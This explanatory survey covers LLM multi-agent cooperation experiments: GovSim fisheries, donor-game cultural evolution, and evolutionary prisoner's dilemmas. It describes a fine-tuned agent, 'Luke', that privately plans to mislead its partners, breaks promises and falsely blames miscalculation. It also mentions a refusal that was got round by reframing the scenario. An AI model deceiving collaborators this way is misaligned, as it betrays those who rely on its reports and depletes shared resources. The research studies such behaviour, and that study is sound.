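| Group | What it includes | Share of utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Persuading, seeking consensus, disagreeing | 54% |
| Information | Sharing facts, pointing out problems, proposing solutions | 45% |
| Relational | Excusing one's own behaviour, punishing others | 1% |

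One of the researchers labelled 100 utterances by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo on 72% of them. Proposing a solution is hard to distinguish from seeking consensus (a suggestion that everybody take 10 tons could be either), so negotiation's lead over information is uncertain. Piatti and colleagues give 22% for the effect of talk and 54% for negotiation in their results section, but 21% and 62% in their introduction.

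In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainability threshold. GPT-4-turbo often argued for catching less than the lake could sustain. An agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject and did not ask for a larger share. The agents rarely made excuses, but all the agents in these groups were copies of one model with the same neutral instructions.

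### A greedy newcomer

In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a practice before a fifth joined them. The first four agents' instructions described them as locals who cared about their village. The fifth agent's instructions were to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether the lake had any fish in future.

The drop in survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3% amounts to three runs out of 15. Average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. The damage varied by setting, as all five fishery runs still lasted 12 months but no pasture run did, and the averages imply that no pollution run did either. Equality stayed near 86 in the fishery and the pasture, so it must have fallen to about 43 in the pollution setting.

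Piatti and colleagues describe one run in which the newcomer took a large amount when it arrived in month 4, then reduced its catches over the following months. They attribute the reduction to the discussions, in which the four established agents urged it to respect their limit.

The fishery groups may also have survived because GPT-4o is so cautious. Four of its agents usually take about 6 tons each a month, or 24 in total, so a greedy newcomer could take another 26 before the stock began to shrink, even if the others never persuaded it to take less. The catches fit this explanation. Groups with a newcomer averaged 81 tons per agent, compared with 71 in ordinary GPT-4o groups. (The paper's appendix compares the 81 tons with a baseline of 108.8, but that is GPT-4-turbo's result.)

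### An agent that plans its excuses

A more recent experiment placed a harmful agent in groups with no slack. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether training a model on documents about people changes how it treats them. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weights model, on artificial news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar documents about the users of AI assistants. The four sets of about 12,000 documents each were based on the same 1,625 situations, but each set attributed a different main motive to users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or simply getting a task done.

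The researchers call the models trained on the first set prosocial and those trained on the second antisocial. They compared the two groups in a trust game, in which the model receives $10 and may send part of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player can return some of it. The antisocial models predicted smaller returns than the prosocial models did, and sent less money to people.

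The antisocial models' distrust was specific to people. When the record showed ten exchanges with little in return, they sent a person $0.08 on average but sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record. When it showed ten generous exchanges, they sent $7.30 to a person and $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants, while the prosocial models sent about $8.60 to each. With no record, even the antisocial models sent more than the original Qwen3-32B did, so the training did not simply remove trust.

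Kumar and colleagues then put the models into the GovSim fishery, with discussion. The reference agents in the table are Qwen3-32B without the documents. All versions, including the reference, also had a short extra round of training to reduce formatting errors in their answers.

| Group of five | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reference agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 112.6 tons |
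| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 81.7 tons |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20.2 tons |
| Four reference, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 108.6 tons |
| Four reference, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 33.8 tons |

Groups of prosocial agents did worse than groups of untrained ones, so training on artificial documents may itself have impaired the models. Such impairment can't explain why a single antisocial agent ruined every group, since a single prosocial agent trained the same way did almost no harm.

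Before each catch, an agent writes out its reasoning, which the others cannot see. In all 15 mixed groups, the antisocial agent's first private reasoning included a plan to mislead the others. It made 39 requests after promising a specific amount, and 32 of them were for more than it had promised. The researchers also compared 36 of its public explanations for a high catch with its private reasoning from that month. In every case, it had already planned to mislead the others or to gain at their expense.

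In one run the antisocial agent, named Luke, caught 30 tons in the first month and then agreed to a limit of 10. Before the second catch, it reasoned that 12 tons was close enough to the limit to pass off as a mistake. When another agent objected, Luke claimed to be making up for a few months of being too cautious, although its only previous catch was the 30 tons. It planned the same excess for the third month. In the fourth it took half of the remaining 30 tons, and the fish stock collapsed.

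These private texts are stronger evidence than the explanations GPT-4o-mini gave after its catches, because the antisocial agent wrote them before acting. They still do not show what happened inside the model. Two other language models labelled the texts without being told which training each agent had received. Humans reviewed the labels, but the researchers did not measure how well independent human readers would agree with them.

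### Did the lies empty the lake?

A second run combined deception and miscalculation. Luke took 25 tons in the first month and the others took 10 each, so the lake recovered to only 70 tons. When two of the others complained, Luke apologised and suggested a limit of 15 tons each. Three of the others endorsed it and the fourth raised no objection, but the safe share was now only 7 tons each.

Luke privately planned to break the agreement and asked for 25 tons again. The others asked for 14, 14, 14 and 4, bringing the total to 71 tons, which emptied the lake. Luke then told the group that it had been aiming for 15 and miscalculated, although the prompt for that reply included a record that it had wanted 25.

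Keeping the agreement would still have emptied the lake, because five agents taking 15 tons each would have asked for 75 tons when only 70 were left. The reference agents had chosen a sustainable catch before anyone spoke, and the conversation led three of them to raise it. After the lake was empty, they still promised to keep to 15 tons the next month.

The averages also suggest that the stock would have collapsed without the lies. Antisocial agents took 23.3 tons in the first month, on average, and their four partners took 10 each, which leaves a stock of about 73 tons for the second month. If all five agents had then taken 10 tons each, the stock would have fallen to about 47 tons, and the third month's catch would have emptied the lake. The real groups lasted slightly longer, 3.7 months. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one careless but apparently honest GPT-4o-mini agent had lasted just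 as long in the experiment by Curvo and colleagues.

Another comparison suggests that broken promises play a limited role in whether groups fail. Kumar and colleagues trained another set of models on texts about misbehaving AI systems and placed one in each group of reference agents. The added agent took more than 10 tons in the first month in 11 of 15 runs, but none of its private texts contained a plan to mislead, and it exceeded its own promises on only 7 of 53 occasions. Groups did better with a member that mostly kept its word, lasting 6.8 months on average, but only 5 of the 15 reached month 12. The two kinds of agent may also have differed in how much they caught, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of honesty.

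Every group in these experiments could talk, so the results don't show how much the antisocial agent's excuses helped it. Running the same agent in silent groups would measure that. The main result seems to extend beyond one model. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo-3.1-32B, another open-weights model, a single antisocial agent again shortened the life of the fishery. However, ordinary OLMo groups were less reliable and collapsed about half the time.

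### Telling agents how they stand with one another

The reference agents in the second run accepted a bad proposal from a member that had just overfished. Agents' beliefs about one another may affect how readily they accept such proposals. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same fishery by changing only the agents' instructions.

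They gave each pair of agents a number from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) to describe their relation. In some groups the number stood for attitude (how favourably the two regarded each other), in others for trust (how far they believed each other's statements) or influence (how they responded to each other's proposals). They showed every agent all the numbers and instructed it to consider them in every decision.

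Shen and colleagues combined survival, over-usage, catch and equality into a score from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to whether the resource lasted. The table shows how many more points groups of three scored when all relations were positive than when all were negative. Each figure is based on five runs per condition.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
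| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

For 10 of the 12 differences, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. The exceptions are Qwen's results for attitude (−13.7 to +63.4) and influence (−52.3 to +15.8), where the direction of the difference is uncertain.

Much of the difference seems to come from hostility lowering scores. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with friendly relations as when relations weren't mentioned. Llama-3.3-70B often gained from friendly relations, but the gain depended on which pairs the instructions mentioned. With positive influence, the gain was 41 points when the stated relations formed a chain and 0.3 when they formed a tree. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen gained in some arrangements and lost in others. Calling all relations neutral was usually worse than not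 mentioning them, with lower scores in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three.

These instructions may affect cooperation without changing what agents say to each other. An agent reads them before its first catch, when nobody has spoken, and an agent told to act on its hostility may simply obey. The experiment shows that a few sentences of background can determine whether agents with the same rules and opportunities to talk cooperate, but it doesn't show how much of this effect is due to what they said.

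Shen and colleagues also tested whether positive relations lead agents to agree on the right answer. Three different open-weights models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, saw one another's answers and could revise their own. When the instructions changed from negative to positive influence, the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus rose from 33.8% to 76.9%. But the share that ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer also rose, from 11.2% to 32%. The agents' quick, polite agreement on the 15-ton limit was a mistake of this kind.

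### When talk is enough

Talk can keep a group within its limit if the members are willing to hold back once they know that the others will. The reference groups of Kumar and colleagues had such members. In a published transcript, all five agents took 10 tons before anyone had spoken, and the discussion only confirmed a figure they had each reached alone. A group can also stay within its limit without talking, as Yuan and colleagues found with agents that divided the lake. Either way, the group needs the right number and has to lower it when the stock falls.

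A defector benefits from talk when the others respond to its promises and overlook how much it has caught. In the second run, the mayor had announced Luke's catch of 25 tons, and the agents could work out that the lake would hold 70 tons. If they had expected Luke to take 25 tons again, they would have known that only 10 more were safe, or 2.5 for each of the other four. Luke's apology and promise let them plan for 14 instead.

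Even if the others had seen through Luke's promise, they could have protected the lake only by accepting a loss themselves. He would still have caught ten times as much as each of them, and nothing they said could have made his 25 tons less profitable. Only a penalty for overfishing, or a law that the program enforces, could do that.

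## Can cooperation grow over generations of agents?

Luke could keep overfishing because the other agents had no way to make it unprofitable. In the donor game, donors can make selfishness unprofitable by giving less to anyone who has given little. Vallinder and Hughes tested whether agents would develop this practice by themselves over ten generations. In each generation, the agents play one game, then the more successful half stay on and newcomers that have read the survivors' strategies replace the rest. This is a form of cultural evolution, in which the population's strategies change through variation, copying and selection while the model itself stays the same.

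The experiment is a simplified picture of how people might come to use agents. A user whose agent does badly may switch to another or borrow instructions that work well for someone else.

### One generation, step by step

All 12 agents in a population run on the same model. Before play begins, each agent reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. Each agent starts with 10 units, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives. Agents switch between donor and recipient after every round, so each donates six times in a 12-round game.

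The instructions tell agents to end with as many units as possible and state that the best-performing half will survive. These two aims can conflict, because an agent that gives nothing may make everyone poorer in the long run and still finish in the top half.

Before deciding, the donor sees a trace of up to three past donations. In the published example, set in round 4, the recipient gave 60% of its units to a partner in round 3. That partner had given 50% to another agent in round 2, and that agent had given 50% to someone else in round 1. The donor learns nothing about what the recipient did before round 3.

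The trace is short, but it shows how the recipient's last partner had behaved. A donor can therefore distinguish a recipient that refused to help a free rider from one that simply kept its units, and norms like stern-judging require this information. Vallinder and Hughes chose the shortest record that would make such a norm possible because the models they tried could not use a full history.

The paper also describes the pairings as arranged so that no two agents meet twice, which would exclude direct reciprocity. This can't be literally true, because each agent plays 12 rounds with only 11 possible partners, and only six of those are ever in the opposite role, since all agents switch roles at the same time. But the prompt for a donation does not list the donor's own past encounters, so agents had little opportunity to repay a particular partner.

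Agents that receive in the last round end up richer than agents that give in it. To correct for this, the program plays each generation's game twice from the same starting point, so that every agent receives in the last round once. It then ranks the agents by their average result, and the top six survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are asked to modify this "advice" into strategies of their own. All 12 start the next game with 10 units again.

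### How the score magnifies generosity

The measure of cooperation is the average holding at the end of a game. If every donor gives everything, six donors give 10 units each in the first round, and the six recipients end up with 30 each. In each later round, these holdings pass to the other six agents and double. After the twelfth round, six agents have 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units each and the other six have nothing, so the average is 30,720.

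For smaller gifts, let *D* be the donor's holding before a round, *R* the recipient's, and *p* the share that every donor gives. After the round the roles switch, and

new donor's holding = *R* + 2*pD*,
new recipient's holding = (1 − *p*)*D*.

If everybody gives half, the 10 and 10 at the start become 20 and 5, then 25 and 10, and after 12 rounds about 577 and 211. The average is 394. Once the game is under way, holdings multiply in each round by roughly *p* + √(*p*² − *p* + 1), which is 1.37 when donors give half and 2 when they give everything. The score therefore grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and small differences in *p* compound:

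| Share that every donor gives | Average holding after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 44% | 238 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 54% | 554 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

A population whose donors give 75% ends up almost nine times as rich as one whose donors give 50%, although its donors give a share only 1.5 times as large. Large gaps between models' scores are therefore easier to judge after converting the scores back into the share donated.

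### The results of 2024

Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten generations five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all 2024 models. Only Claude's average score rose over the generations, with increases in three of the five runs. Gemini's average changed little, although several runs improved for a while and then fell sharply. GPT-4o's score fell in all five runs, but only slightly in absolute terms because it started so low.

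In the charts of a 2025 conference summary by Vallinder and Hughes, the axis for individual runs extends to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. If all donors in a population gave the same share of their units, they would need to give about 81%, 55% and 21%, respectively, to reach those levels. The top of Claude's scale is therefore 150 times the top of GPT-4o's, but the share given would be less than four times as large, which is still a substantial difference.

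A population's initial level of cooperation seems to have mattered. In the three Claude runs that succeeded, first-generation donors gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that populations starting below some threshold of cooperation may be bound to end in mutual defection. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if the starting level had no influence, the two failures would be the two lowest starters one time in ten.

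### What the strategies looked like

Because the strategies are written as sentences, anyone can read how they changed. One Claude agent from the first generation starts by donating 40%. After that, it gives the average of the donations in the trace, but never less than 10% or more than 70%.

A Claude agent from the tenth generation starts by donating 62%. After that, it takes a weighted average of the donations in the trace, with about three quarters of the weight on the recipient's own, adds 19% and keeps the result between 28% and 89%. If the recipient gave less than 24%, the agent donates less, but never below 25%. Its strategy also includes small random adjustments and a bonus for the last 14% of rounds, which never takes effect because the agents don't know when the game will end.

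The added 19% probably matters more than the rest of the strategy. If all 12 agents followed the first-generation strategy, every gift would stay at 40% and the average holding would end at 172. If they all followed the tenth-generation strategy, and the 19% means percentage points, gifts would climb to the 89% cap within four rounds and the average holding would end between 8,000 and 10,000. The agents in a real population had different strategies, so neither figure describes an actual run. Another published first-generation Claude strategy already adds 10% to the average of what the agent sees, so rules of this kind did not have to evolve from nothing.

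GPT-4o's strategies moved the other way. One first-generation agent starts by giving 20%, then raises its gift by 10% if the recipient gave more than half and lowers it by 10% if the recipient gave less. A tenth-generation agent starts by giving 6% and increases its gift only if some donor in the trace gave more than half. A population of such agents would keep giving 6%, since none would give enough to trigger an increase. Over twelve rounds, 10 units would grow to about 14.

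Gemini's strategies contain few numbers. They use the phrase "moderate donation" in both generations, and by the tenth they also include forgiveness for recipients that improve. The strategies of all three models became more complicated over time, so complexity alone does not produce generosity.

### Did the agents judge one another?

Vallinder and Hughes repeated the experiment with gifts multiplied by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. Claude's cooperation again grew, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's shrank. Shortening the trace so that donors saw only the recipient's last donation made more difference. Claude's improvement was weaker, and the occasional rises in Gemini's scores disappeared.

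Claude agents may have used the longer trace to decide whether a recipient's refusal was justified. But a longer trace also lets donors see how generous the population is in general, which would help them match that level. Vallinder and Hughes leave both possibilities open. Hughes leaned towards the second in an early 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*. He said that in preliminary follow-up tests, Claude agents seemed to treat a recipient that had given nothing the same whether or not it had been punishing a free rider.

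The tenth-generation strategy described above fits that observation. It penalises any recipient that gave less than 24%, whatever that recipient's partner had done. This is closer to image scoring than to stern-judging, so indiscriminate helpers could still let defectors spread, though ten generations may be too few to show it.

### Three explanations for the rise

Claude agents may have done better than GPT-4o agents partly because they started out more generous. In each model's best run, Claude's first generation gave far more than GPT-4o's but not much more than Gemini's. Starting generosity doesn't explain why giving then rose by an average of 4.35% per generation in Claude's best run but only 1.23% in Gemini's.

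Selection against free riders could explain a continuing rise. If donors ignore the trace, the stingiest agents keep the most and survive, so selection reduces generosity. Selection can increase generosity only if donors give stingy recipients so little that they fall into the bottom half. Vallinder and Hughes looked for this effect by comparing how much survivors and eliminated agents had given. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and two generations of GPT-4o's.

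This suggests that stingier GPT-4o agents usually did better. The evidence for Claude is weak, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. Six generations out of ten is close to what chance would produce, and the figure comes from a single run, which they chose because it ended with the highest score.

The remaining explanation is that a model may tend to make any strategy slightly more generous, or slightly less, when it rewrites one. Newcomers rewrite the survivors' strategies rather than copying them, so this tendency could change cooperation even without selection. Biologists would call it a mutation bias. Genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, but Vallinder pointed out in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that people who modify a tradition usually have some idea of what they want to improve. A model that has read six strategies and their scores may also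 make changes with some improvement in mind.

Selection and rewriting can raise scores by the same amount, so scores alone don't show which one occurred. Suppose a generation gives 50% on average, and the next consists of six survivors and six newcomers. If the survivors gave 52% and the newcomers copy them faithfully, the new generation gives 52%. If the survivors gave only 50% but the newcomers rewrite their strategies to give 54%, the new generation again averages 52%, and the population becomes richer by the same amount.

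Records of individual donations are only partial evidence of a bias in how new agents rewrite strategies. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors of the previous generation, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less, as such a bias would produce. However, most of these strategies base each gift on what others have given, so the same strategy produces larger gifts among more generous agents. New agents also see only the surviving strategies and their scores. Vallinder and Hughes propose isolating the bias by testing new agents' strategies against a fixed population, but they did not run this test. In their conference summary, they give generous starts and selection as the causes and do not mention rewriting.

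### A population without selection

Another way to separate the two is to switch selection off and see what still changes. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using agents that neither cooperate nor compete directly. In each round, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 all answer the same arithmetic question, such as the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question.

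An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and receives 100 for every answer. In one market it pays a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In another there is no fine, but it pays 1 unit for every token it writes (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves. The program then randomly picks one of the five most profitable survivors and has the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for a newcomer.

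The rules put the first agents under heavy pressure. An agent in the market with fines has to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the agents started at 37%. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and they started at about 309. Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts was given the payment rules or the results, so any adaptation had to come from some prompts surviving rather than from planning.

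The neutral condition has no payments and no bankruptcies. In each round the program removes two agents at random and replaces them with newcomers whose prompts are rewritten versions of randomly chosen ones. Prompts still vary and newcomers still inherit them, but success makes no difference. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times for 25 rounds:

| | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
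|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, and selection accounted for about half of that rise. Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral populations, where agents disappeared at random. Selection added 27 points compared with those populations.

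In the market that charged for tokens, selection appears stronger under the same comparison. Accuracy fell by 27 points from the first round to the last, but it ended 57 points below accuracy in the neutral populations. If rewriting tends to make prompts more careful, selection had to overcome that tendency to lower accuracy.

The size of the bias is uncertain. With ten runs and a correction for the number of tests, the rise in the neutral condition is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.117), so it could be chance. Accuracy in both markets differs significantly from the neutral condition, as does token use in the market that charged for it. The extra token use in the market with fines does not differ significantly from the neutral result, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the other three changes to selection and leave the cause of this one open.

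They also traced which of the 20 founding agents still had descendants at the end. In the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs. This never happened in the neutral condition, but only 6.7 of the 20 founding lines survived there on average, so two thirds had died out by chance. In a donor game with just 12 agents, a strategy can likewise take over because its rivals were unlucky.

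The market that charged for tokens did not reward accuracy. Accuracy collapsed because Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more often right when it writes out its working, and selection favoured prompts that suppressed that working, such as "You are a silent calculator". Selection can therefore change a trait that it does not act on directly, which is another reason not to infer the cause of a change from its direction.

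Researchers could apply the study's design to the donor game. If a random half of the agents survived each generation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generosity still grew, selection would not be needed to explain the growth. Leaving the scores out of the advice as well would show whether newcomers were deliberately imitating success. The study itself doesn't show that Claude had a bias towards generous rewriting, since it used another model, another task and newcomers that knew less.

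### Rewriting has habits of its own

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) examined repeated rewriting without selection or a task. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked it to modify the program, then to modify each new version in turn, for 300 steps. They did this with 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs.

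The model mostly repeated the same program structures. In 87% of the 150 chains, it produced fewer than 20 different structures, and most changes only swapped details such as left for right. A conventional method that replaces random parts of the program produced about 143 structures in the same number of steps, so the language allows many more.

The variety in a chain depended on the wording of the instruction in ways that are hard to predict. Telling models to include "exploratory modifications" led to about 140 structures per chain, while telling them to apply "a small mutation" led to fewer than two. Variety also differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to a single structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once.

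These are programs, not strategies for sharing, so the study doesn't show whether rewriting favours generosity. It does make it less safe to assume that newcomers' strategies vary neutrally around those of the survivors. Selection also needs variety. If every GPT-4o newcomer writes a version of the same cautious strategy, there is no generous one to select, even in a population that would reward it. In the published GPT-4o examples that state an opening gift, the gift is 20% in the first generation and 1% or 6% in the tenth.

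### One model at a time

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude "reliably" produces cooperative communities, especially when donors can spend resources to punish a recipient. Three successes in five runs of the game without punishment hardly justify "reliably". They plotted ten further Claude runs but reported the first-generation donations, on which the threshold idea is based, only for the original five. More runs would not have been expensive, since a full run of ten generations cost $10.21 with Claude and $0.09 with Gemini.

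Every population in the main experiment consisted of copies of one model. Vallinder described one informal trial of a mixed population on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. It began with four agents of each model, and each generation added two more of each. The scores were only slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. He thought that the GPT-4o agents had at first benefited from the others' generosity, and that the others had then become more guarded. If he is right, how well Claude agents do among themselves is a poor guide to how well they would do in a mixed population.

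The prompts varied little too. Vallinder tried some alternatives but didn't test them systematically. GPT-4o cooperated when instructed to, but reminding it that others would return its help made surprisingly little difference. It gave much more when all agents had the personality that he expected to be most cooperative. Even so, he never saw its cooperation grow from one generation to the next. Instructions can evidently raise a population's initial level of cooperation without producing the upward trend that distinguished the Claude runs.

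Vallinder and Hughes point out that the donor game may also suit some models because descriptions of it were common in their training text, and they expect that models could behave differently in other dilemmas. The upward trend has not proved general. When Willis and colleagues let strategies from three newer models spread according to their payoffs in other games, large groups ended up mostly selfish, with low welfare.

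## What happens when people copy the most profitable agents?

In the donor game, each newcomer wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. Most people would probably simply copy an agent that earns more than theirs, by switching to the same model or giving their own agent the same instruction. A population can become selfish this way even if nobody wants it to, as long as selfish agents earn more than the agents around them.

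### Two models of copying

Evolutionary game theorists often describe such switching with the Fermi rule. A user compares earnings with a random other user and copies that user with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × *d*)),

where *d* is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, and *β* sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and *β* is 1. A user who earns 0.4 then copies one who earns 0.7 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57%. If the richer user makes the comparison, the probability of copying the poorer one is 43%. A single comparison is not far from a coin toss, but the bias adds up over thousands of them. With *β* at 4, the poorer user copies 77% of the time.

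In the Moran process, an older model, everyone plays everyone else, and then one player is copied, with probability proportional to its total earnings. The copy replaces a random player, so the population stays the same size. A kind of player that dies out cannot return, and the process repeats until only one kind is left.

If earnings made no difference, each kind of player would take over in proportion to its share of the initial population. Four aggressive players out of 12, for example, would take over in a third of runs. If they take over less often than that, aggression is a disadvantage.

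### Aggression between two players

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) applied the Moran process to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies, rather than choose one move at a time, under an aggressive, cooperative or neutral instruction. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into computer programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Two cooperators earned 3 points each per round and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner nothing.

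The researchers used three styles of prompt. One described the game directly, another added a step in which the model criticised and rewrote its strategy, and the third described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game-theory terms. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one of these situations, in which academics could share or hide their findings. It stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

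For each combination of model, prompt and attitude there were 25 strategies, from which a player drew a new one for every match. These are ChatGPT-4o's average points per round with the direct prompt:

| Opponent | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Neutral player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

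When an aggressive player meets a cooperative one, it earns 2.09 and the cooperative player earns 1.55, but both earn much less than cooperative players earn with each other. Most cooperative and neutral strategies resemble tit-for-tat, so they stop cooperating with a partner that exploits them.

Whether aggression spreads therefore depends on how many cooperative players can meet one another. In a population with four players of each kind, the table implies total scores of about 22.8 for an aggressive player and 27.2 for a cooperative one. The next copy then has a 30% chance of being aggressive, compared with 33% if copying were random. With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, all three kinds score almost exactly 21.4, so none has an advantage. The simulations match this calculation. Aggressive players took over in 14% of the balanced populations and in 66% of those where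 they started as two thirds of the players.

In balanced populations, aggressive players took over in 4% to 19% of runs across both models and all three prompts. But neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, so about two thirds of the players in these populations were cooperative in practice.

This advantage weakened when each move had a 10% chance of being flipped to its opposite by mistake. Aggressive takeovers became more frequent in all six balanced comparisons and reached 37% in one. Claude's cooperative strategies reacted badly to accidental defections, and with the direct prompt their average score against one another fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes also make aggressive players harder to detect, because an occasional deliberate defection looks like another mistake.

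### The same test with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. All runs started from a balanced population, and players made no mistakes. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players, followed by the percentage that ended with only cooperative ones. Neutral players took over in the remaining runs.

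| Model | Direct prompt | Real-world situation | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 49 | 5 / 48 | 23 / 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 49 | 24 / 47 | 21 / 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 42 | 19 / 43 | 27 / 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 53 | 12 / 45 | 4 / 70 |

Cooperative players won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and neutral players narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive players won less often than the 33% expected by chance in all 12. Because the neutral and cooperative strategies are so similar, the aggressive players' poor results are stronger evidence of a cooperative bias than the cooperative players' lead in 10 combinations.

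Zúñiga Bolívar calls GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four, whereas OpenAI's model came last in the donor game. The change may be due more to the game than to the model, since ChatGPT-4o had already produced 53% cooperative outcomes in the 2025 version of this test. GPT-5.4 Mini's lead depends on the prompt that asks for self-criticism. With the direct prompt, its 2% rate of aggressive takeovers does not differ significantly from the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

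A model can also score well here because its aggressive strategies earn too little to spread. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated. They earned just over 1 point per round against every kind of opponent, because opponents soon stopped cooperating too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated in 41% of rounds even with one another, earned about twice as much and took over the population more often.

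Running the simulation 500 times makes its results precise, but each combination of model and prompt still has only 75 strategies, and another set might produce a different ranking. Each company's own model also turned its strategies into code, so the differences between companies may partly reflect programming. The two Google models also differed considerably from each other. In the harshest condition, with an aggressive majority and frequent mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive players took over in up to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance.

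### From pairs to groups of 64

In their 2026 study of hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues replaced pairs with groups and found much less cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies as programs for three games, under either a collective or a selfish instruction. Each model wrote 512 programs per instruction for each game, or 9,216 in total across the three models.

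In all three games, a player either cooperates or defects. In this version of the public goods game, a player keeps or contributes 1 unit, and the fund doubles. In the collective-risk game, everyone gains 2 units if at least half the group gives up 1 unit each. In the commons, a player harvests lightly or heavily from a stock that grows back.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. Users began evenly spread over the six possible combinations, so half had asked for a selfish strategy. In every generation they played in random groups and then compared payoffs under the Fermi rule, with *β* at 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. After 2,000 generations, welfare efficiency was as follows:

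| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 65% | 4% |
| Collective-risk game | 57% | 23% |
| Commons | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, every contribution adds one unit to the group's total, so welfare efficiency equals the share of cooperative choices. In groups of 64, about one in 25 choices was cooperative.

The large groups' 23% in the collective-risk game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. That group still does better than the worst possible result, in which 31 players contribute but fall one short of the number needed, so they lose their contributions and gain nothing. Willis and colleagues confirm that the large groups never averted the disaster.

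The contrast did not depend on the details of copying. In groups of 64, the three efficiencies were 19%, 26% and 24% with *β* at 0.25, and 1%, 24% and 8% with *β* at 4. Groups of four stayed between 49% and 94% throughout. When users played 16 games per generation instead of four, no efficiency changed by more than two percentage points.

### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute part of the difference to competition between groups, which biologists call group selection. Within a mixed group, defectors earn more than cooperators. But a group of only cooperators earns more than the other groups, so others copy its members. If half of the 512 users are cooperators, about eight of the 128 groups of four contain only cooperators. With eight groups of 64, the chance that a given group contains only cooperators is about one in 18 billion billion.

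Lucky groupings alone are not enough. In a group of four, a contributed unit returns half a unit to its giver, so a player who always contributes loses half a unit each time, whoever else is in the group. Cooperators also need to stop contributing when others don't cooperate.

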